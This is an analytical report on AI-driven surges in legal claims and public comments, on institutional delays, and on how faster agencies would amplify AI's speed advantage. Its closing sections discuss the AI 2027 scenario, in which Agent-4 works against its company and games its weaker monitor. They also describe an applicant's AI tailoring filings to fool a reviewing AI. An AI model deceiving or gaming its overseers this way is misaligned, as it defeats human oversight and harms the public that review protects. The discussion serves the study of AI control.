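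Guy and Tomlinson are cautious about attributing the rise in judicial reviews to AI, because caseloads have always gone up and down for many reasons and the rise looks less dramatic beside the mid-2010s. They also note that AI should affect judicial review less than complaints to a public body, which cost little or nothing to make. If AI is already driving up judicial reviews, its effect on ordinary complaints is probably larger. Ombudsmen, who investigate complaints about public services, also report rising caseloads, but the cause is uncertain.

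If the new cases are weaker than the old ones, more of them should fail. In judicial review, a claimant needs a judge's permission to go ahead, so many poor claims should mean that judges refuse more often. In social security appeals, claimants should win a smaller share of their appeals. They won 60% of those decided at a hearing in April to June 2026, the same share as a year earlier. But the average case was 37 weeks old when it closed, so most of the recent surge hasn't reached a hearing yet. If the share stays near 60%, the extra appeals will have exposed thousands of wrong decisions.

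### Mass-produced public comments

Comments on proposed rules can multiply in the same way. The roughly 90,000 form letters about the withdrawal of the NEPA regulations were easy to group, but AI could word each one differently. At five minutes each, the letters would then take one official 7,500 hours, or more than three and a half years of full-time work.

AI can group letters by meaning as well as by wording, so an agency with a tool like CommentNEPA wouldn't need to read them all one by one. It could also give a single answer to 90,000 versions of the same point. A campaign that uses AI to raise hundreds of different technical objections would be harder to handle, because each might need an expert's reply.

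### What institutions do about the volume

The simplest response is to make people write less. *Birss eyes page limit for litigants in person to state their case* (Rose, 2026) reports that Lord Justice Birss, Vos's successor, has suggested a strict page limit for people without lawyers. The Administrative Court already allows at most 40 pages for the main statement of a claim. Under its 2026 guide, careless use of AI can lead to costs orders or the end of the case, according to *New Judicial Review Guidance Explained* (Lancefield, 2026). The court now decides whether a case is urgent solely from what the applicant writes on one form.

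Limits may be less necessary than the 282-page claim suggests. In Legal Cheek's *AI is helping litigants in person draft better submissions* (2026), the Lady Chief Justice, the most senior judge in England and Wales, says many judges find AI-assisted submissions shorter and easier to digest. Both accounts rest on judges' impressions, and both could be right, since one person may ask a chatbot for a summary and another for every possible argument.

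The Fair Work Commission has tried more measures than most. Since 20 October 2026, anyone who uses generative AI to prepare a document must disclose how they used it and check the facts and citations. If the document is careless, the commission can give it less weight, order its author to pay costs or dismiss the case, according to Mondaq's *Fair Work Commission Releases New AI Guidance*. But disclosure depends on honesty, and costs orders come after the other side has done the work. Costs orders are also rare because the commission normally makes them only for vexatious or unreasonable conduct, according to Corrs Chambers Westgarth's *AI-assisted Fair Work Commission Claims* (2026).

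The commission has also limited settlement conferences to one hour, when some used to take more than two, according to The Lawyer Mag's *Shortened settlement conferences at Fair Work Commission driven by heavy caseloads*. That frees staff now, but if fewer cases settle, more will go to a full hearing, which takes longer.

A bill introduced in June 2026 would let the commission decide some cases on written submissions if both sides agree. It would also make people with a history of hopeless applications ask permission before filing again. The permission requirement may affect few people. In Cohen-Sasson's data, 79% of the plaintiffs behind AI-flagged complaints were filing for the first time in the sample, compared with 70% of the others.

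Fees reduce filings more directly, but a modest fee doesn't stop a surge. British employment tribunals charge nothing, while suing in an American federal court costs $405, and pro se filings there nearly doubled anyway. The share of pro se plaintiffs who got the fee waived fell from 42.3% to 35.9%, so most of the extra plaintiffs could apparently pay. A much higher fee would deter more filings, but it would also keep out people with good claims and little money.

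### Would automated intake restore the balance?

AI could also sort cases as they arrive. The Fair Work Commission uses AI for a first assessment of enterprise agreements, the collective pay deals it must approve, but rules out generative AI for decisions, according to APS AI Tracker's *Fair Work Commission*. Shah and Levy suggest that US courts could go further by letting judges use AI for more of their work, sending simple cases to specialised staff, or even creating a new lower court that sorts the simplest cases mostly with AI.

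Such tools would have to help the British employment tribunals close 2.3 times as many single claims just to stop the backlog growing. The assistant that Los Angeles tested on default judgments cut reviewers' time by about a quarter. If a similar tool did the same for all the work on employment claims, the tribunals could close about 8,200 each quarter instead of 6,100, and the backlog would still grow by 5,800. A tool that only checks whether a claim is complete would save less, because the queue for a judge would remain.

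A faster tribunal may also attract more cases. Some people with a good claim don't file because they expect to wait two years, and a shorter wait would change their minds. That is good for them, but their cases use up part of the capacity that the AI created. The growth must end eventually because the number of people with a grievance is finite, but nobody knows that number, and Hatcher sees no sign of the increase levelling off.

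Applicants' AI will also adapt to the checks. If intake software rejects claims that lack dates, a chatbot will supply dates, and the one Hatcher tried would make up a story. Checks on the text will therefore become much less useful as a filter. Checks against outside records, such as an employer's payroll file that confirms when a job ended, should stay useful longer because the applicant's AI can't write those records. An inspector who visits the roof provides a similar safeguard for automatic solar permits.

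Automated intake could let offices keep up with the extra filings when decisions depend on facts a computer can verify. When a judge has to decide whom to believe, automated intake is more likely to shift the wait from filing to the hearing.

AI may be most useful before people file. A public tool could tell them that their claim is too late or belongs in a different court, and nearly half of the AI-flagged complaints in Cohen-Sasson's data ended before the defendant answered. By contrast, Hatcher's chatbot encouraged him to file a claim with no reasonable prospects. An official tool would need to be very accurate, because a person it wrongly discouraged would never reach a judge who could correct the mistake.

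## Which delays exist on purpose, and could they be removed?

Some delays exist because a legislature or a court wanted something to happen before a decision takes effect, unlike the queues at Britain's employment tribunals, which nobody designed. Faster software can shorten these deliberate delays only if it serves the same purpose in another way.

| What the delay is for | A rule that provides it | Length |
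|---|---|---|
| People can learn of a plan and object | English councils must consult neighbours about a planning application | 21 days |
| Evidence can appear | Ecologists in England look for great crested newts in ponds during the breeding season | Mid-March to mid-June |
| The loser can appeal before harm is done | The winner of a US federal lawsuit normally can't collect the money at once | 30 days |
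| A named person answers for the decision | An official reads the file and signs | No set length |
| The trouble of acting deters abuse | California makes gun buyers wait before they collect the weapon | 10 days |

### Waits for people and waits for nature

Neighbours lose part of the 21 days they have to respond to a plan before they hear about it. If a neighbour first sees the notice on a lamp post after ten days, they have 11 days left. If the council messaged every household on the first day, it could cut the period to 11 days and leave that neighbour no worse off. An AI that explained the drawings and helped write the objection would save more time. But people who are in hospital or abroad may still need the longer period, and so may a residents' association or tribal council, which has to meet before it can take a position.

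The comment period seems to affect decisions. Raab and colleagues, who built CommentNEPA, cite research showing that public participation has a statistically significant influence on environmental reviews. They also warn that agencies could lose the public's trust if they misread comments. The Northern Alaska Environmental Center wants the public to have the same information and opportunities as agencies and developers. That would be a fair condition for shortening the comment period, but when the group wrote, federal staff were the main testers of PermitAI and most of its public tools were not yet available.

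AI can do less about delays set by nature. Newts return to ponds in spring, so a developer who misses the survey season has to wait for the next one, however quickly an AI could write the report. Surveyors traditionally visit a pond four times to check for newts. Laboratories can now find newt DNA in a single water sample, which saves a lot of work, but the sample still has to be taken in the right weeks of the year.

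English officials removed most of this wait by changing the rule. In areas with "district level licensing", a developer can pay for new ponds elsewhere and skip the survey. Danko, Hernandez and Wagner report in *Recent NEPA Case Law (2025)* that an American appeals court similarly let agencies in 2025 assume a protected species was present instead of surveying the site. An applicant who accepts this assumption may pay for unnecessary protection but can save up to a year. AI could improve this trade-off by predicting, from old surveys and satellite images, which sites are likely to need protection.

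Time to appeal matters most when the harm is hard to undo. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that a state must offer welfare recipients a hearing before it stops their payments, because someone with no other income can't wait to be repaid. A company's lawyers could use AI to decide within a day or two whether to appeal, so lawmakers could probably shorten the 30-day appeal period for companies. People who open the letter late or don't understand it need the time more than they need AI. Danko and colleagues count three appeals in 2025 over what should follow a faulty NEPA review, and the court didn't cancel the agency's decision in any of them. Letting a decision stand while the agency corrects its review makes sense for a fence, which can be taken down, but much less for logging an old forest.

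AI has already weakened one deterrent to legal claims, the effort of writing them, although no law was designed to use effort this way. AI does less to weaken rules that require people to wait. In 2016 a federal appeals court upheld California's ten-day wait even for gun buyers who pass the background check sooner, partly because the wait gives people time to cool off. An instant check would not give them that time. Another appeals court ruled against New Mexico's seven-day wait in 2025, but on constitutional grounds unrelated to the speed of the check.

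### Must a person make the decision?

The main US rule on AI in federal decisions is memorandum M-25-21, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued in April 2025. It applies to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. A use can be high-impact whether or not a person oversees the decision, so the memorandum doesn't require an official to make every such decision. According to the National Law Review, agencies must test the tool before using it, assess its effects, ensure adequate human oversight, offer affected people a remedy or appeal, and stop using tools that don't meet the requirements.

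The rule remains in force, but agencies follow it unevenly. They had until 3 April 2026 to comply. FedScoop asked 28 agencies about their progress for *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, and some did not reply. The Department of Veterans Affairs documented its safeguards for 90 high-impact uses and withdrew or retired four others. The Environmental Protection Agency and the Department of Energy relabelled some tools as not high-impact, which exempted them from the requirements. The Departments of Justice and Homeland Security had published no update. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had identified no high-impact uses.

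In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees federal hiring, explained when human review takes an AI tool out of the high-impact category. MeriTalk's *OPM Tells Agencies to Expand AI Across Federal Hiring* reports that the official must independently review the supporting data and the reasoning. If officials merely ratify the AI's answer, the use counts as high-impact. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026) presents the guidance as a way to get more AI into hiring. The guidance also limits how much working time AI can save, because an official who must read the applicant's record saves only the time it takes to find and summarise information.

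Some agencies may not have enough staff for this kind of review. In *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*, Will (2026) attributes that assessment to a technology official at the Department of Agriculture. An office that keeps the review requirement without enough staff will either build up a backlog or sign without reading.

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right against decisions based "solely" on automated processing if the effects are legal or similarly significant. Exceptions apply where a contract requires such a decision, the person explicitly consents, or a law authorises it with suitable safeguards. A government can therefore automate decisions on permits or benefits if its legislature passes such a law.

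Courts have read "solely" broadly, so an agency can't escape the article by adding a token signature:

- In the SCHUFA case (December 2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that a German credit agency's score was itself an automated decision when a lender relied heavily on it, even though the lender formally made the choice.
- In a case about Uber drivers (April 2023), Amsterdam's court of appeal found that the company's staff had played little more than a symbolic part in shutting down drivers' accounts.
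- In February 2025 the Court of Justice ruled on a customer whom a phone company had refused a contract costing €10 a month. She was entitled to a clear explanation of how the automated assessment had used her data.

The Court of Justice and OPM thus apply similar tests, since both look at how much the person relied on the machine. The protection may weaken in Europe. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed letting companies automate a contract decision even when a person could make it. The European Parliament and the member states would have to agree to the change. Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 already permits most fully automated decisions if people can ask for a human review afterwards. Humans then need to review only the contested cases, which would save a lot of time if few people contest.

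### Robodebt and the Dutch childcare benefits affair

Australia's Robodebt scheme compared the income that welfare recipients reported each fortnight with annual figures from the tax office. Where the two differed, software could spread the annual income evenly over 26 fortnights. Someone who earned A$26,000 in six months and lawfully drew benefits for the other six then appeared to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, even while on benefits. Staff used to check such differences before demanding money. Without that step, the government went from sending about 20,000 notices a year to as many as 20,000 a week, and recipients had to prove the software wrong, sometimes with payslips from years earlier.

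The government conceded in court in November 2019 that a debt based on this averaging was unlawful. A judge later put the total wrongly claimed at about A$1.76 billion, from some 433,000 people. The government agreed to refund more than A$700 million, and a royal commission reported on the scheme in 2023. In September 2025, nearly six years after the concession, the government agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation for a scheme that had lasted about four years.

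The Dutch tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as childcare benefit fraudsters between about 2005 and 2019. A small error, such as a missing signature, could cost a family a whole year's benefit. From 2013 a risk model helped pick applications for closer checks, and it rated applicants without Dutch nationality as riskier. The cabinet resigned over the affair in January 2021. The government promised victims at least €30,000 each. By 2025 about 70,000 parents had asked for redress, and the government had recognised more than 40,000 as victims but was still settling their claims.

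In the Dutch cases, officials made the decisions, but they often didn't know why the model had picked a file. Appeals gave little protection either, because the country's highest administrative court accepted the all-or-nothing repayments until October 2019. In Australia, members of an appeals tribunal rejected the averaging as early as 2017. The government kept using it and didn't challenge those rulings in a higher court, where a loss would have bound it. An official's approval and a right of appeal protect people only when the official can see the evidence and the government changes its practice after it loses.

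Robodebt also gives a rough idea of the harm a skipped check can cause. The faster process saved staff some time on each file, but officials, lawyers and judges then spent years undoing the results. A government would need to be very sure of its software before dropping the check on decisions that take money away from people, because mistakes there do much more harm than wrongly approving a solar panel.

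### Do hurried reviews lose in court?

Agencies would save little by hurrying environmental reviews if opponents often defeated those reviews in court. Rossetti raised this concern early, in *Addressing NEPA-Related Infrastructure Delays* (2021), a paper for the free-market think tank R Street. He warned that forcing agencies to write shorter or faster reviews could make delays worse, because courts might send the work back. He also described a correlation between preparation time and court victories, but the figures he cites show how often opponents sue, not how often they win.

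Those figures come from *Measuring the NEPA Litigation Burden* (Ruple and Race, 2020), which uses government data on 1,499 lawsuits from 2001 to 2013. A litigation ratio of 1 in the table means that an agency's share of lawsuits over environmental impact statements (EISs) matches its share of the statements. The last column covers rulings on all kinds of NEPA review, and the paper gives it only for the agencies sued most often.

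| Agency | Median years for an EIS | Litigation ratio | Rulings the agency won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Energy Regulatory Commission | 2.3 | 1.1 | |
| Department of Energy | 2.7 | 0.7 | |
| Forest Service | 2.9 | 1.4 | 55% |
| Department of Defense, without the Army Corps | 3.1 | 0.6 | |
| Bureau of Land Management | 3.8 | 1.0 | 56% |
| Fish and Wildlife Service | 4.2 | 1.8 | 71% |
| Army Corps of Engineers | 5.2 | 0.5 | 66% |
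| Federal Highway Administration | 6.9 | 0.3 | 70% |

Faster agencies do face somewhat more lawsuits, but the pattern is weak. Ruple and Race acknowledge that it isn't statistically significant (p = 0.21), so chance alone could easily produce it. Across these eight agencies, the correlation between time and lawsuits is about −0.45, but it shrinks to −0.09, nearly zero, without the highway agency. Agencies also do different work, which could affect how often they are sued. The Forest Service, for example, approves logging, which environmental groups watch closely, so it might face many lawsuits at any speed.

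The link between review time and winning in court is just as uncertain. Of the agencies with a figure in the last column, the two fastest did worst, which fits the worry about haste. But the National Park Service, which isn't in the table, took a median of 6.35 years and won only 51% of its rulings. Agencies also won less often with more thorough documents. They won 68% of rulings on categorical exclusions, 62% on environmental assessments and 58% on impact statements, probably because the longest documents cover the most disputed projects.

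A lawsuit can wipe out the time an agency saves on a single project, as Ruple and Race argue, since the median NEPA case lasts 23 months, but faster reviews could still save time on average. *NEPA Litigation Over Large Energy and Transport Infrastructure Projects*, a study of 355 projects, found that 28% of those that needed an EIS faced lawsuits before construction. Suppose rushing multiplied that risk by 1.4, the Forest Service's figure, to about 39%. The extra 11 percentage points, at 23 months each, would add about two and a half months to the average project if every lawsuit stopped work. The Forest Service's median EIS takes about eight months less than the median for the whole government. Rushing would therefore still save time on average, unless it also made agencies lose many more cases.

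Rulings since the Supreme Court's *Seven County* decision of May 2025 make the worry look even weaker. Bloomberg Government's *Environmentalists Push Reluctant Courts to Probe Permit Reviews* quotes one appeals court as saying that "the era of searching NEPA Review is over". According to Danko and colleagues, agencies won 71% of the year's appeals rulings overall and 92% of the dozen or so that followed the decision, so they won fewer than 60% of the earlier ones, though the numbers are small. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, the fastest agency in the table, won all eight of its cases that year.

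WilmerHale's *One Year After Seven County* (2026), a law firm's study of 44 rulings that applied the Seven County decision, found that agencies won more than 80% of them. Agencies lost some cases because their reviews left out necessary detail. One court threw out a Forest Service analysis because its maps and plans were too vague for the public to comment on properly. AI could help agencies avoid some of these defeats by checking whether a draft explains every choice. But it could also fill gaps with confident text that has no factual basis, which a court might notice.

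But almost all these rulings concern reviews that took years under the old rules, rather than the 28-day impact statements that the Interior Department introduced in 2025. The National Law Review expects a lawsuit over a mine approved through the emergency procedures to test how far those procedures can go. Until courts have ruled on several of these much faster reviews, nobody can say whether agencies will lose because they moved too quickly. WilmerHale also expects opponents to rely more on other laws, such as the Endangered Species Act, so lawsuits may still cause delays even if agencies win NEPA cases.

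### Is the procedure worth the time?

The law professor Nicholas Bagley argues in *The Procedure Fetish* (2019) that American lawyers see procedure as the source of the government's legitimacy, and so respond to its failures by adding more procedure. Each extra step gives well-organised opponents another chance to object and makes officials more cautious, which favours the status quo. Bagley thinks the public also judges a government by whether it gets things done, so procedure that prevents action can weaken the legitimacy that lawyers hoped to protect.

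Jennifer Pahlka, a former White House technology official, reaches a similar view in *Recoding America* (2023). While helping California's unemployment agency with its pandemic backlog, she met a claims worker who still called himself the new guy after 17 years because the rules took so long to learn. An AI that knew every rule could help such an office, but it might also remove the pressure to simplify the rules, which applicants would still have to deal with.

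Supporters of NEPA reform point to lawsuits that last years and usually fail. The Breakthrough Institute's *Understanding NEPA Litigation* analysed 387 appeals from 2013 to 2022. Agencies won about 80% of them, according to The Smokey Wire's *The Breakthrough Institute NEPA Litigation Report* (2024), so the institute concludes that the lawsuits mainly cause delay. Solar power is affected most, with lawsuits against nearly two thirds of the large projects that needed an impact statement. The Institute for Progress's *Breaking the NEPA Litigation Doom Loop* argues that a procedural law shouldn't halt useful projects for years over harmless errors.

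Critics dispute the 80% figure. Legal Planet, an environmental law blog, notes that it leaves out settlements, some of which gave the plaintiffs what they wanted, and that the government wins most lawsuits of any kind. Most decisions never reach a court. Ruple and Race estimate that about one in 450 does, but they count tens of thousands of minor actions a year, so the estimate is of little use for judging large projects. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Revisiting Pro NEPA Studies* accepts Ruple and Race's data but argues that it supports reform.

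Others argue that speed comes at the expense of people with less power. A mining company can usually get a meeting with the officials who decide, while a nearby village may be heard only through the comment period and the threat of a lawsuit. Xuereb (2026), in *The Price of Speed*, argues that weaker environmental review redistributes the costs of development rather than reducing them. She notes that Congress passed NEPA after oil spills, polluted rivers and deaths. If a rushed review misses a polluted well, the project finishes sooner, but the people who drink from the well are harmed.

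Much of the disagreement is about who uses the procedure. Rossetti's breakdown of plaintiffs from 2001 to 2013, which leaves out mixed groups, gives 59% public interest groups, 20% individuals and citizen associations, and 3% Native American tribes. Bagley's supporters can cite these figures as evidence that organised interests use the procedure, and its defenders can reply that scattered residents need an organisation to sue for them. Environmental groups also seem to choose their cases with some care, because they won 35% of their NEPA cases in the trial courts, against 16% for other plaintiffs. Both readings are partly true, which is a reason to judge each rule separately. A 21-day notice is a small burden on a developer and gives neighbours their only chance to speak, while a lawsuit that stops a solar farm for two years over a harmless mistake does much more damage than good.

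Both sides of the debate over the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) blame underfunded agencies for some delays that serve no purpose. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Permitting Reform and the Incidence of NEPA as a Source of "Delays"* reviews more than 40 studies, defends the law, and attributes delays to thin budgets and poor coordination between agencies. It cites a study of the Forest Service in which environmental assessments and impact statements took up only about a fifth of a project's planned time. The Institute for Progress, which wants to limit lawsuits, also says that underfunded agencies cause delays before anyone sues. Congress could pay for more staff without reducing the time people have to object.

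## What would faster institutions mean for an AI that outpaces people?

With more staff and better software, agencies could decide sooner for everyone who applies, including applicants who let an AI do nearly all the work. Those applicants would gain the most, because they spend most of their time waiting for a decision. Some writers on AI count on slow institutions to limit how fast AI changes the world, so shorter waits may weaken that limit as well as lower the cost of a permit.

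### Why institutions might slow a fast AI

In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that inventing new AI methods, building products from them and spreading those products through the economy each have their own limits on how fast they can go. They think AI does most of its good and harm once people deploy it, so a sudden advance in what models can do need not cause a sudden change in the economy. They expect the large effects to take decades, however fast AI research becomes.

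Safety concerns explain part of the delay. Narayanan and Kapoor compiled about 50 ways in which organisations use machine learning to make decisions about individuals, based on predictions such as who will commit a crime. Most rely on simple statistical techniques that are decades old. More complex models can fail in ways that testing misses. A hospital tool for predicting sepsis looked accurate in its maker's tests but missed two thirds of cases in real hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics.

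Habits and organisation explain much of the rest. Electric power took nearly 40 years to show up in productivity figures after Edison's first central generating station, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings around production lines. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours. These figures are two years old, so they are weak evidence of use today.

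Amodei instead starts by asking how much being smarter helps with a given task. It may not help when something else is the limit, just as more pilots don't help an air force that has run out of planes. Some of the limits on his list are absolute, such as the speed of light. He expects legal limits to loosen with time, much sooner than Narayanan and Kapoor do, although he thinks regulation or misplaced fear has reduced the impact of nuclear power and supersonic flight.

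The argument still has defenders. Curl and colleagues applied it to legal services in 2026. Farrell and Shalizi (2026), in *AI as Social Technology*, mock forecasters who expect AI to dissolve "the dross and cruft of human institutions". All of these writers are discussing AI that people use lawfully, and the wait for permission does not slow an AI that acts without it.

### The reply that the limit is temporary

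*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) tells the story of a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems learn to do AI research. Early in the story, in late 2026, the Department of Defense buys more from OpenBrain, but the department's bureaucratic procurement process delays the new systems' arrival.

In the scenario AI 2027, the speed of government hardly matters by September 2027 to the AI company at its center. The company runs 300,000 copies of a system called Agent-4, each thinking about 50 times as fast as a person, and makes a year's progress in AI methods every week. The main thing holding it back is a shortage of computing power for experiments. All the research happens inside the company, so no agency has to approve it.

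Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that fast research changes nothing until somebody deploys the result. But in the story OpenBrain is the first to use its own AI, and it puts Agent-4 in charge of its cybersecurity. A company needs no permit for that, but it does need permission for the data centres and power lines that the research depends on, as developers in Texas found when the state paused grid approvals in 2026. Bureaucracy may therefore slow AI research mostly by delaying construction.

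Governments can also remove delays for projects they favour. In the *AI 2027* scenario, China nationalises its AI research and sends more than 80% of its new chips to a special zone at a nuclear power plant. The Interior Department's 28-day impact statements already favour oil, gas and uranium projects over wind and solar. A government that saw itself in an AI race could offer data centres the same treatment.

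Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that countries will race to lower their standards for using AI, because accidents mostly hurt people nearby and a careless government would harm its own citizens first. They note that countries raced to build nuclear weapons but never raced in the same way to build nuclear power stations. They accept that a government in a great-power conflict might tolerate the accidents to help its AI industry win, though they saw no sign of this when they wrote. The 28-day reviews concern energy, but they suggest that a government will accept much less thorough checks on projects it considers urgent.

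A less dramatic version of the reply does not depend on a race. Employment tribunals that receive 282-page claims from chatbots have a strong reason to adopt AI themselves. AI can also help an office redesign its own procedures, whereas electric motors could not help factory owners plan a better factory. In a comment on Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, a reader asks what happens to their argument if AI reduces the bottlenecks on which it depends. The record so far favours Narayanan and Kapoor, since most of the large cuts in waiting have come from rule changes and few from AI. But a fast applicant benefits from shorter waits whether they come from rule changes or from AI.

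*AI 2027* can't settle how soon any of this will happen. According to a note added in November 2025, its forecasts at publication had 2027 as the single most likely year for such powerful AI, with median estimates somewhat later.

### What shorter waits do to the AI's lead

Suppose a project needs 100 days of processing by an agency and 200 days of work by the applicant, one after the other. An AI does the applicant's share in 10 days. People finish in 300 days and the AI in 110, so the AI is 2.7 times as fast. In general:

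advantage = (P + H) / (P + A)

Here P is the number of days the agency takes, H is the number of days people need to do their work, and A is the number of days the AI needs. The agency treats both applicants alike, so P is the same in the numerator and the denominator.

| Agency processing | People finish in | AI finishes in | AI's advantage | Advantage if the AI needs only 1 day of work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
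| 100 days | 300 days | 110 days | 2.7 | 3.0 |
| 40 days | 240 days | 50 days | 4.8 | 5.9 |
| 10 days | 210 days | 20 days | 10.5 | 19.1 |

Automating the agency helps both applicants, but the AI saves a much larger share of its time. Cutting processing from 100 days to 10 shortens the people's project by 30% and the AI's by 82%.

The last column shows the effect of making the AI ten times as fast. The advantage rises only from 2.7 to 3.0 when the agency takes 100 days, but nearly doubles when the agency takes 10. In Amodei's terms, faster institutions raise the return on extra intelligence, and they would give companies more reason to build faster systems.

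The middle row describes an agency that has automated what it can and still has 40 days of deliberate waiting, such as a comment period. With that wait, even an AI that did its own work instantly would be only six times as fast as people. The wait also delays people by 40 days, so a government that wanted to cap AI's speed advantage this way could reserve the wait for projects that are dangerous or hard to undo.

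The ratio can mislead for a single project, though, because the AI finishes 190 days ahead in every row. The ratio matters when each project has to wait for the one before. In such a chain, the AI completes about three projects a year with the slow agency and 18 with the fast one, while people complete 1.2 and 1.7.

Slow processing holds an AI back much less when its projects don't depend on one another, because copies of the AI can start a hundred of them on the same day. Amodei believes that many of the most important discoveries in biology, perhaps most, are independent in this way. The first approval would still take 100 days, but the other 99 could arrive with it if the agency had enough staff to handle a hundred applications at once. Otherwise the applications would queue, and everyone would wait longer.

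The example also assumes that people work without AI, which is increasingly unrealistic. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the fair comparison is between an AI and people who use AI, and they think human slowness matters in few real tasks. If people with good tools needed 50 days instead of 200, the AI would be 1.4 times as fast with the slow agency and 3 times as fast with the fast one. That lead is much smaller, but it still roughly doubles when the agency speeds up. The remaining gap comes from the time people spend checking and deciding, so competition would push firms to cut that time.

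### Could oversight speed up as well?

Agencies also inspect sites, revoke licences and issue emergency orders. AI could speed up all of this work, which would make faster approvals less risky because they could stop a bad project sooner.

How much sooner the agency must stop faulty projects depends on how many projects it approves. By Little's law, a basic result in queueing theory, the number of faulty projects running at any time equals the number that start each month multiplied by the average number of months before someone stops them. Suppose an agency approves 100 projects a month, 2% of them are faulty, and each faulty one runs for a year. Then 24 are running at any time. If AI lets the agency approve 400 a month, the number rises to 96 unless the agency stops them sooner. Stopping them after three months instead of twelve would keep the number at 24. Stopping them after one month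 would cut it to eight, making the public safer than before despite four times as many approvals.

The example counts projects but leaves out how much harm each one does. A faulty project run by a fast AI may do more damage in a month than one run by people, so the agency might have to be even faster.

According to Dave and colleagues, nearly 2,000 drug factories, 42% of those registered with the US Food and Drug Administration, were overdue for a safety inspection in 2024. AI could help the agency choose which factories to visit first and read their records beforehand, but someone still has to go and look at the equipment. Software could check more if companies filed their records as data. In 2024, the US tax service spent $8.65 to process a paper return and 23 cents to process an electronic one.

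The threat of losing a licence can be a strong check even when regulators rarely carry it out. Narayanan and Kapoor credit it with some of the safety of American self-driving cars. Cruise put its cars on the road more aggressively than its rival Waymo and had worse safety results, and they think losing its licence was a big part of why it fell behind. Collecting evidence faster would make that threat more credible. But even if an AI collected the evidence in a day, people would often still be entitled to a hearing before the government took something away from them. Robodebt showed how badly a fast process can go when the government is the one making the accusation.

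Some emergency measures can be fully automatic. After the 2010 "flash crash," in which automated trading probably played a part, regulators introduced circuit breakers, rules that halt trading when prices move too far. These rules work as fast as the trading they control, and they are easy to justify because a false alarm does little harm and trading soon resumes. Closing a water treatment plant by mistake would do much more damage, so few emergency orders could follow the same model.

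Kapoor and Narayanan raise another worry about emergency powers in their 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They warn that governments that restrict AI by emergency declaration or executive order tend to ask for more such powers as the technology improves. They prefer ordinary policymaking that makes society better at withstanding harm, for example by helping hospitals and power grids defend their computers. This takes legislation, money and cooperation between agencies, and they admit that the American government is bad at it after decades of accumulating procedure. The procedure that slows a fast AI therefore also slows the defences against it, which weakens the case for leaving institutions slow.

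### Which side automates first, and who pays?

So far, efforts to speed up approvals are ahead of efforts to speed up inspections. PermitAI, Denver's plan checker and England's PlanAssist all serve people seeking permission. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission hopes AI will cut inspectors' paperwork, but that is a modest aim compared with an 18-month limit on reactor reviews.

The American permitting act of December 2026 also speeds up approvals and makes most permits harder to revoke, so an agency could use AI to find a problem within days and still need a long time to act on it.

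The imbalance exists because developers know how much each month of delay costs them and will lobby or pay to avoid it. The people an inspection protects usually don't know it protected them, since the accident never happens. Inspectors therefore depend more on general budgets, which have been shrinking at many of the agencies that adopt AI.

Fees could correct part of this. Dave and colleagues note that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission must recover about 100% of its budget from fees, at roughly $318 per hour of a professional's time, so the companies it oversees already pay for that oversight. Other agencies could charge a fee for each fast approval and spend the money on later inspections. The oversight budget would then grow with the number of projects, as the Little's law example suggests it must. The money wouldn't help at once, because agencies would need time to hire. The commission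 took an average of 148 days to hire someone in 2023, which is longer than the AI in the example needs to finish its whole project, even with the slow agency.

Companies sometimes pay for safety even when no rule requires it, because accidents can ruin them. Narayanan and Kapoor think this will often be enough, with regulation to fill the gaps, but they say it fails when harm is hard to trace. A car crash can be traced to the carmaker, but it is hard to attribute a teenager's depression to the way a social media feed ranks posts, and regulators were slow to act on social media. Firms have little reason to pay for faster oversight of AI projects whose harms are spread out or appear years later, so taxpayers would have to.

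### When AI writes the application and AI reviews it

The reactor licensing model, in which AI agents for the two sides question each other, leaves the final safety decisions to people. Understaffed offices may be tempted to drop that safeguard. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, requiring an official to approve every AI decision removes most of the time saved, so such review either becomes a rubber stamp or loses out to a faster, less safe process.

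The applicant's AI and the reviewer's AI may share the same blind spots. Suppose the applicant's AI makes a serious mistake in ten applications out of a hundred. A reviewer who thinks differently and misses one mistake in ten would let one bad application through. A reviewer that is a copy of the same model may miss six of the ten mistakes, for the same reason the first copy made them. These numbers are invented, but the test of AI-drafted environmental reviews gives some grounds for concern. AI judges in that test rated Codex's drafts above Gemini's, while the human specialists, who saw only selected drafts, preferred Gemini's.

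Agencies could reduce this risk by using a model from a different company than the applicant did, if they knew which model that was. Physical checks would help more, since an inspector on the roof doesn't share the software's assumptions.

People could also lose the ability to judge the result. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's staff can barely follow Agent-4's work, and their role is roughly that of a company's board of directors. The same could happen slowly in a licensing office. Officials who have approved good drafts for ten years may no longer know how to write one or recognise a bad one, and those who learned the job by writing drafts themselves will retire. The signed record that Dave and colleagues propose would let an outsider trace a decision afterwards, but only if somebody who understands reactors reads it.

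The applicant's AI might also influence the reviewer. Companies have long tried to impress and befriend their regulators, and an AI could tailor an application to please a particular reviewing system in ways that no official would notice. *AI 2027* describes a worse hypothetical case, in which an AI called Agent-4 works against its own company much as a corporation tries to capture its regulator. An older and weaker system, Agent-3, monitors Agent-4, which has learned what looks good to Agent-3.

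Narayanan and Kapoor are more confident. They list ways for people to keep control without approving everything, including audits, actions that people can reverse, and simple, reliable systems that oversee more capable ones. They also predict that AI will not do much better than trained people at persuading someone to act against their own interest. Even if they are right, that would not help much here, because an official who approves a polished but faulty application isn't acting against their own interest. Their case for audits seems stronger. In the scenario, Agent-3 does find signs that Agent-4 is working against the company when it adds noise to copies of Agent-4 and their results on some safety tasks improve. But the managers hesitate because a Chinese rival is two months behind, a problem that better monitoring would not have solved.

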